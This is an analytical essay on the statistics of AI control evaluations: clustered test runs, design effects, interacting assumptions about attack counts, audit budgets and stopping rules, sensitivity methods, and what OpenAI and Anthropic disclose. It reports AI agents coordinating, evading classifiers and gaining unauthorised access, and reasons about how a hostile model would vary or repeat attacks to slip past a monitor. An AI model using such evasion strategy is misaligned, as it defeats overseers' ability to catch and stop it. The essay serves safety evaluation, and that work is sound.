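None of these counts measures safety against a hostile model. Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders, so the incidents are evidence about what the models tend to do when given a difficult or impossible task. A hostile model might have attacked in every run, or waited for a better opportunity. The counts also can't be used to estimate how well safeguards work, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and the METR investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

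The dependence between runs is more relevant to control evaluations. Evaluators already assume that a hostile model's copies coordinate perfectly. The OpenAI incident makes that assumption seem less far-fetched, because hundreds of agents coordinated, though imperfectly, on a channel that nobody had meant to give them.

### What clustered runs are worth

Statisticians measure clustering with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. Suppose that test runs fall into groups, such as runs that share a server, and that each run has the same overall probability p of failing. If one run in a group fails, the probability that another run in that group also fails is

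p + ρ(1 − p)

If ρ is 0, this equals p, so one failure doesn't change the probability of another. If ρ is 1, either every run in the group fails or none does. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.2, one failure raises the probability of failure for each other run in the group from 1% to 20.8%.

Runs can be correlated even when the agents don't communicate. Suppose that 35% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and that agents misbehave in 20% of runs on impossible tasks and 1% of runs on the rest. The overall rate, p, is 7.7%. The correlation between runs on the same task is the variance of the misbehaviour rate across tasks divided by p(1 − p), or about 0.12. An evaluator who ran each task 20 times and treated the runs as independent would overstate the effective sample size by a factor of about three.

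That factor is called the design effect. For a group of m runs, the variance of the number of failures is the sum of m individual variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large. The total is

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent runs would give only the part before the square brackets, so

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would estimate the failure rate equally well. A test of 1,200 runs in 60 groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.2, has a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so it is equivalent to 250 independent runs. If none of the 1,200 runs fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/250 = 1.2%, instead of 3/1,200 = 0.25%.

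| Correlation within groups of 20 | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 615 | 0.49% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 114 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 5% |

The 1.2% bound is close to the worst case for a correlation of 0.2. It assumes that failures come in clumps of about five and that most groups have none, so a test can easily miss them. If each group had its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a common model for rates that vary), the same clean test would give a bound of about 0.66%. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine the bound, but both figures are well above 0.25%.

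The size of the groups matters as much as the correlation. If evaluators spread the 1,200 runs over 240 servers, with five runs on each, the design effect falls to 1.8 and the test provides as much information as 667 independent runs. If all 1,200 runs share one server, the test provides only as much as five. A group of any size provides at most as much information as 1/ρ independent runs, so adding runs to the same server eventually adds almost no information.

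Applying this to the AISI incident would require knowing the correlation between runs, which nobody has published. If the design effect were 2, the interval around 8.2% would widen from 4.5–14.4% to 3.6–17.8%. Correlation would also affect when to stop testing. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. Any such rule will stop too early if it treats correlated runs as independent.

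A test without failures also provides no information about how failures cluster. Evaluators could calculate the correlation between suspicion scores in the same group, but scores may cluster much less than failures do. OpenAI cautioned in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Repeating the tests in the same settings would not remove that limitation.

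### Fewer failures, but larger ones

When runs are correlated, a test without failures is weaker evidence of safety, but a deployment can also be less likely to have any failures. If 1,200 deployed runs each have a 0.1% chance of failure, the expected number of failures is 1.2 whether or not the runs are correlated. The chance of at least one failure is about 70% if the runs are independent, but only 0.1% if they all fail or succeed together.

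| How the runs fail | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 1.7 |
| In groups of 20 that fail together | 5.8% | 21 |
| All together | 0.1% | 1,200 |

The company is much better off in the last row if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and better off in the first row if it can repair one or two failures but not hundreds at once. An attack by 700 agents would practically never occur if each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of joining.

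Evaluators have to make the same assumption about independence in the test as in deployment. Suppose all 1,200 runs in a test were clean, and the company wants a 95% upper bound on the chance of at least one failure in 1,200 deployment runs. If all the runs are independent, the failure rate could be as high as 0.25% per run, which gives a 95% chance of at least one failure in deployment. If the runs in each set of 1,200 all succeed or fail together, the test amounts to a single trial, and the bound is again 95%. But an evaluator who assumed independence in the test and complete correlation in deployment would report a bound of only 0.25%.

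That combination could be justified if the test runs were isolated and the deployed copies were not. The copies would then share something the test runs lacked, such as a way to exchange messages, and the failure rate measured in isolation might no longer apply. At OpenAI, a much larger share of agents took part after one agent's breakthrough, so contact may have changed the failure rate as well as the correlation.

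A hostile model could also choose how closely its copies' attacks are correlated. Suppose it has 20 copies and many methods of attack, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor. Suppose also that the monitor always responds to the same method in the same way. If all the copies use one method, there is a 5% chance that they all succeed. If each uses a different method, and detecting one attack doesn't stop the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, but almost no chance that all of them do. A model that needs one success would therefore vary its methods, while one that needs 20 at once would use the same method everywhere. A red team that has to run every copy independently can test only the first plan.

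## Varying the assumptions together, and what published safety documents disclose

In a safety estimate, changing the number of attacks and the stopping rule together can raise the risk from 63% to 99%, even when changing either one alone has no effect.

With the idealised monitor, auditors who read 10 of every 1,000 changes catch 37% of attacks, and auditors who read 40 catch 60%. Suppose the model attacks either once or five times, each attack escapes detection independently of the others, and one success is enough to cause harm. After detecting an attack, the company either ends the deployment or only blocks that attack. The table gives the chance of harm for all eight combinations.

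| After a detection | Attacks planned | Risk at 37% detection | Risk at 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment ends | 1 | 63% | 40% |
| Deployment ends | 5 | 63% | 40% |
| Company only blocks the attack | 1 | 63% | 40% |
| Company only blocks the attack | 5 | 99% | 92% |

In the bottom row, the company avoids harm only if auditors catch all five attacks, so the risk at 37% detection is 1 − 0.37⁵ = 99.3%. The number of attacks and the stopping rule interact. Extra attacks raise the risk only if the deployment continues after the first detection, and the stopping rule matters only if the model would attack again.

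### Changing one setting at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time from a baseline, restoring each input before changing the next. Its results can depend on the baseline. If the baseline is 37% detection, one attack and a deployment that ends when an attack is caught, better detection lowers the risk by 23 percentage points, and changing either of the other settings has no effect. If the baseline has the same detection rate but five attacks and a company that only blocks the attacks it catches, better detection lowers the risk by 7 points, while changing either of the other settings lowers it by 36.

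*How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) criticises varying one input at a time, partly with a geometrical argument. Suppose each input can range from −1 to 1, with a baseline of 0. The possible combinations fill a square if there are two inputs, a cube if there are three, and a higher-dimensional cube if there are more. An analyst who moves one input at a time from the baseline never gets further than 1 from the centre, so every point tested lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills 79% of the square and 52% of the three-dimensional cube, but only 8% of a six-dimensional cube and 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one. The corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, are all outside it.

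A control evaluation has at least six settings, from the audit budget to the order of moves. Six settings with two values each give 64 combinations, and an analyst who changes one setting at a time tests only seven of them, including the baseline.

The method takes little computation and makes it easy to see which input caused a change in the result. It is also accurate when the inputs don't interact, because their separate effects then add up. But an analyst can't tell from the seven results whether the inputs interact.

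### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based methods change all the inputs together and work out how much of the variation in the result comes from each. They use two measures named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a result Y and an input X,

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

total-effect index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

where E is an average and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order index is the share of the variance that an input explains by itself. The total-effect index adds the input's interactions with the others, by fixing everything else and measuring how much variance remains.

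If all eight combinations in the grid are equally likely, the average risk is 62.6% and the variance is 0.047. The average is 51.5% with one attack and 73.6% with five. Each is about 11 points from the overall average, so the number of attacks alone accounts for 0.11² = 0.012 of the variance, or 26%.

| Setting | Share of variance by itself | Share including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 19% | 22% |
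| Number of attacks | 26% | 54% |
| Stopping rule | 26% | 54% |

The middle column adds up to 71%, and the remaining 29% comes from interactions, almost all from the one between the number of attacks and the stopping rule. The analysis that started from a single attack and a shutdown had found no effect for either of these settings. (The last column adds up to more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every setting it involves.)

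These indices depend on how likely the evaluators think each value is. If they are 95% sure that the company would shut the model down, the detection rate by itself explains 72% of the variance instead of 19%. The standard formulas also assume that the inputs vary independently, which is doubtful here because a hostile model would choose its number of attacks based on the stopping rule. If the model always picks the number that suits it best, only the stopping rule and the detection rate remain as inputs. If each value is again equally likely, the stopping rule then explains 87% of the variance and the detection rate 10%. Evaluators who publish Sobol indices therefore also need to publish the probabilities they assumed and say which inputs they let the hostile model choose.

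### Reporting every combination

Another approach is to run the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and show all the results. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel called this a multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They applied it to a psychology study that had linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political attitudes. The original researchers had made several debatable choices when preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile. Steegen and her colleagues repeated the analysis for more than a hundred combinations of such choices and found that whether the results were statistically significant often depended on the combination.

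The grid is a small multiverse in which the risk ranges from 40% to 99%. If a company were willing to accept a risk of 50%, three of the eight combinations would pass. No real company should accept that much risk, but the threshold suits the invented figures. The share of combinations that pass depends on which ones the evaluators chose to include, so it isn't the probability that the deployment meets the standard. If they added ten attacks as a third possibility, four of twelve combinations would pass, even though the deployment was the same.

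A multiverse is most useful for finding which combinations of assumptions exceed the threshold. In the grid, all four combinations with 37% detection exceed it, so at that detection rate the company doesn't need to settle the argument about attack frequency. At 60% detection, the only combination that exceeds it is five attacks and a company that keeps the model running.

### How far a setting can move

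Break-even analysis finds the value of an assumption at which a decision would change. If a detection ends the deployment, auditors must catch at least half of all attacks to keep the risk at or below 50%. With the idealised monitor, that means auditing 23 of each day's 1,000 changes. A company planning 40 audits a day could therefore lose 17 of them to staff shortages and still keep the risk within the limit.

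If the company only blocks attacks, the answer depends on how many the model makes. For k attacks, the required detection rate is 0.5^(1/k).

| Attacks planned, each blocked if detected | Detection rate needed | Audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 23 |
| 2 | 71% | 73 |
| 5 | 87% | 192 |
| 10 | 93% | 308 |

With 40 audits a day and no shutdown, a second attack is enough to change the decision. The table varies two settings together because finding a break-even point for one setting while holding the others at a baseline would have the same weakness as any other one-at-a-time analysis.

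The method also works for an uncertain promise. Suppose the company says it will shut the model down after the first detection, but managers under commercial pressure might keep it running and just block each attack they detect. At 60% detection and with five planned attacks, the risk is 40% if they keep the promise and 92% if they don't. The overall risk reaches 50% when the chance of a broken promise is 19%. A board member who knows the managers may be able to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that, even if nobody can defend an exact probability.

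### Levels and rankings

Some decisions require only a ranking of the options. For instance, a company that has already decided to deploy a model may be choosing between 10 and 40 audits a day. In every row of the grid, 40 audits leave less risk than 10, so the ranking holds even though the risk ranges from 40% to 99%.

It is less clear how much better 40 audits are. In the first three rows, they reduce the risk by 23 percentage points, raising the chance of avoiding harm from 37% to 60%. In the last row, they reduce it by only 7 points, but the chance of avoiding harm rises elevenfold, from 0.7% to 7.8%. A manager considering whether the other 30 audits are worth doing would still have to decide what to assume about the adversary and the stopping rule.

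When two options differ in more than one respect, like the earlier pair of companies with different detection rates and stopping rules, which one is safer can depend on the number of attacks. In the grid, blocking with 60% detection is safer than shutdown with 37% detection against one attack, but riskier against five. The order already reverses at two attacks, where the risk is 64% with blocking and 63% with shutdown. If the model will make either one attack or five, blocking is safer as long as the chance of five is below about 44%.

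A ranking can also reverse when the options differ in only one setting. For example, if upfront and random auditing are the only two schedules available, their order reverses when the chance that the model can tell the time passes 75%. But adding audits never helps an adversary in these examples if everything else stays the same. An evaluator who can show that a change works in the same direction under every plausible assumption can recommend it even when people disagree about the level of risk.

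### What OpenAI has published

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That context includes the audit budget, the stopping rule and the length of the deployment, so a reader would expect a safety case to state them.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.) OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment, according to The Indian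 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They therefore can't supply a deployment length or an estimate of safety in use.

OpenAI's guidelines do include a stopping rule. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that a training run must pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time. The guidelines also call for monitors with high recall (a high detection rate). Neither news account gives the time limit, the required recall or an audit budget.

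The same guidelines require someone from another team to challenge the safety case in a dissenting report that independently assesses the risk, and the training team must reply. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, and auditors must have enough access to verify the argument, as 卜 explains. The dissenting author would be well placed to recompute the risk under different settings if the training team handed over the inputs.

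OpenAI had set time limits for a stopping rule a month earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. If an alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the affected activity.

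Up to an hour can therefore pass between the concern and the pause. In the running example, a model working around the clock would write about 42 more code changes in that time. If it made all five planned attacks within the hour, the pause would prevent none of them, and the company would be in the bottom row of the grid even though its policy was to stop after a detection. The outcome would be even worse if detected attacks took effect while staff were investigating. The rule also pauses "affected activity", so someone has to decide whether that means one agent, every agent on the same task or every copy of the model.

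By November, OpenAI had extended its account to deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company now monitors all its internal deployments that use tools. This coverage is useful to know about, but it doesn't establish the detection rate, because a monitor can check every action and still fail to recognise an attack.

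Outsiders can't always check a figure even when a company publishes it. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) covered OpenAI's proposal that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published values for its own models. Citing TechCrunch, InfoCom reports that these values come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, so the same perplexity limit could mean different things at different companies.

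### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, rates the model's overall alignment risk as "very low". Monitoring of its use inside the company found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house.

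A reader needs the total number of completions to convert the percentage into a number of attempts. Out of a million completions, 0.01% is 100, and out of a billion it is 100,000. The figure also excludes any attempts the monitors missed, and it measures the model's propensities, not the chance of harm if the model were hostile.

The card does report some results under more than one condition. Anthropic tested responses to harmful requests in single exchanges and longer conversations, with and without safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before a user's message). The instructions improved results in both kinds of conversation. These tests concern misuse by people, but they show that a developer can publish results under several settings without much difficulty.

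Anthropic discusses hostile models at more length in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report is 186 pages long and makes its argument about misalignment more formally than its arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons.

Two of the report's claims correspond roughly to the two factors in the basic risk calculation, the chance that a model is hostile and the chance of harm if it is. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. If they did, it considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated", compared with "likely" for misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts. Anthropic is therefore less confident in its safeguards in the case closest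 to the one a control evaluation assumes, and its argument there depends more on such a model being improbable.

The combined risk depends on the probabilities that such words stand for. With invented figures of 5% for the misalignment and 60% for successful mitigation, the risk is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. With 1% and 75%, also invented, it is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25%, one-eighth as large. Both pairs are possible readings of the same two phrases in ordinary English.

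Outside reviewers can see more than the public, though their access varies. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier model, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials. METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but thought more analysis would improve some parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi sums up METR's position as agreeing that the risk is low but questioning the methodology.

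Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives outsiders more figures to calculate with. It covers incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

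By these counts, the scan sent 1.9% of transcripts for review, close to the 2% audit budget in the running example. The incident rate varies far more, from one in 47,000 transcripts in the original search to one in 120 million in the later scan, because Anthropic searched a much broader set of transcripts the second time, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. The scan's detection rate is also uncertain. It found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The uncertainty is greater if those four aren't typical of the incidents nobody knew about.

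The table compares what these publications contribute to a sensitivity analysis.

| Publication | What it states | What varies | What an outsider could recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training guidelines, as reported by The Indian Express and 卜 | Automatic pause after an unanswered priority alert | No figures to vary in either account | No safety figure |
| August monitoring rule, as reported by Help Net Security | 30 minutes to issue an alert and 30 to clear it | Coverage, according to the model's capability | Longest planned delay before a pause, one hour |
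| Opus 5 system card from Anthropic | Under 0.01% of monitored completions flagged | Length of conversation and safety instructions, in misuse tests | Maximum number of flagged completions, given the total |
| Risk report from Anthropic | Likelihood of misalignment and of mitigation, in words | Kind of misalignment, reversibility of the harm, internal or external use | Which cases have the weaker grades |
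| Incident assessment from Anthropic | Transcripts scanned, transcripts reviewed, incidents found | Search method and set of transcripts | Share sent for review and incidents per transcript |

To fill in the grid, an outsider would need the share of staged attacks that auditors catch at the planned budget, a definition of what stops after a detection, and the number of attacks the developer allows for. None of the figures in the table is enough to do this.

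### One number or a range

A single conservative number is easy to use because a board or regulator, which has to say yes or no, can compare it with a threshold set in advance. If developers report a range from 40% to 99%, supporters of the deployment will quote 40% and opponents will quote 99%. Redwood Research's worry about flattering results also applies to every setting that a developer may argue about.

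But an estimate based on the worst combination of assumptions in the grid doesn't reflect whether a company has a good stopping rule. At 60% detection, the estimate is 92% whether the company has a tested shutdown procedure or none. If evaluators assume a reliable shutdown instead, the estimate falls to 40%, but readers can't tell from the figure alone that it depends on an optimistic assumption about the company.

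A range makes such assumptions visible only if the evaluators include the inconvenient ones. If they left out the possibility that the company keeps the model running, the range would narrow to between 40% and 63%, and the estimate would look fairly precise. The width of a range is therefore a poor sign of honesty by itself, and readers also need a list of the settings used and the reasons for excluding others.

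Evaluators can combine the two approaches by treating each setting according to who controls it. The adversary chooses how often to attack, so evaluators can take its best option from the grid and report the resulting risk. The company chooses its audit budget and stopping rule, so evaluators can report a separate figure for each policy: 63% or 40% with a shutdown after the first detection, and 99% or 92% without one. The remaining settings are unknown facts that neither side chooses, such as whether the model can tell the time. For these, a break-even probability is more informative than a range from 0% to 40%, because it shows how sure the company would have to be before relying on upfront auditing.
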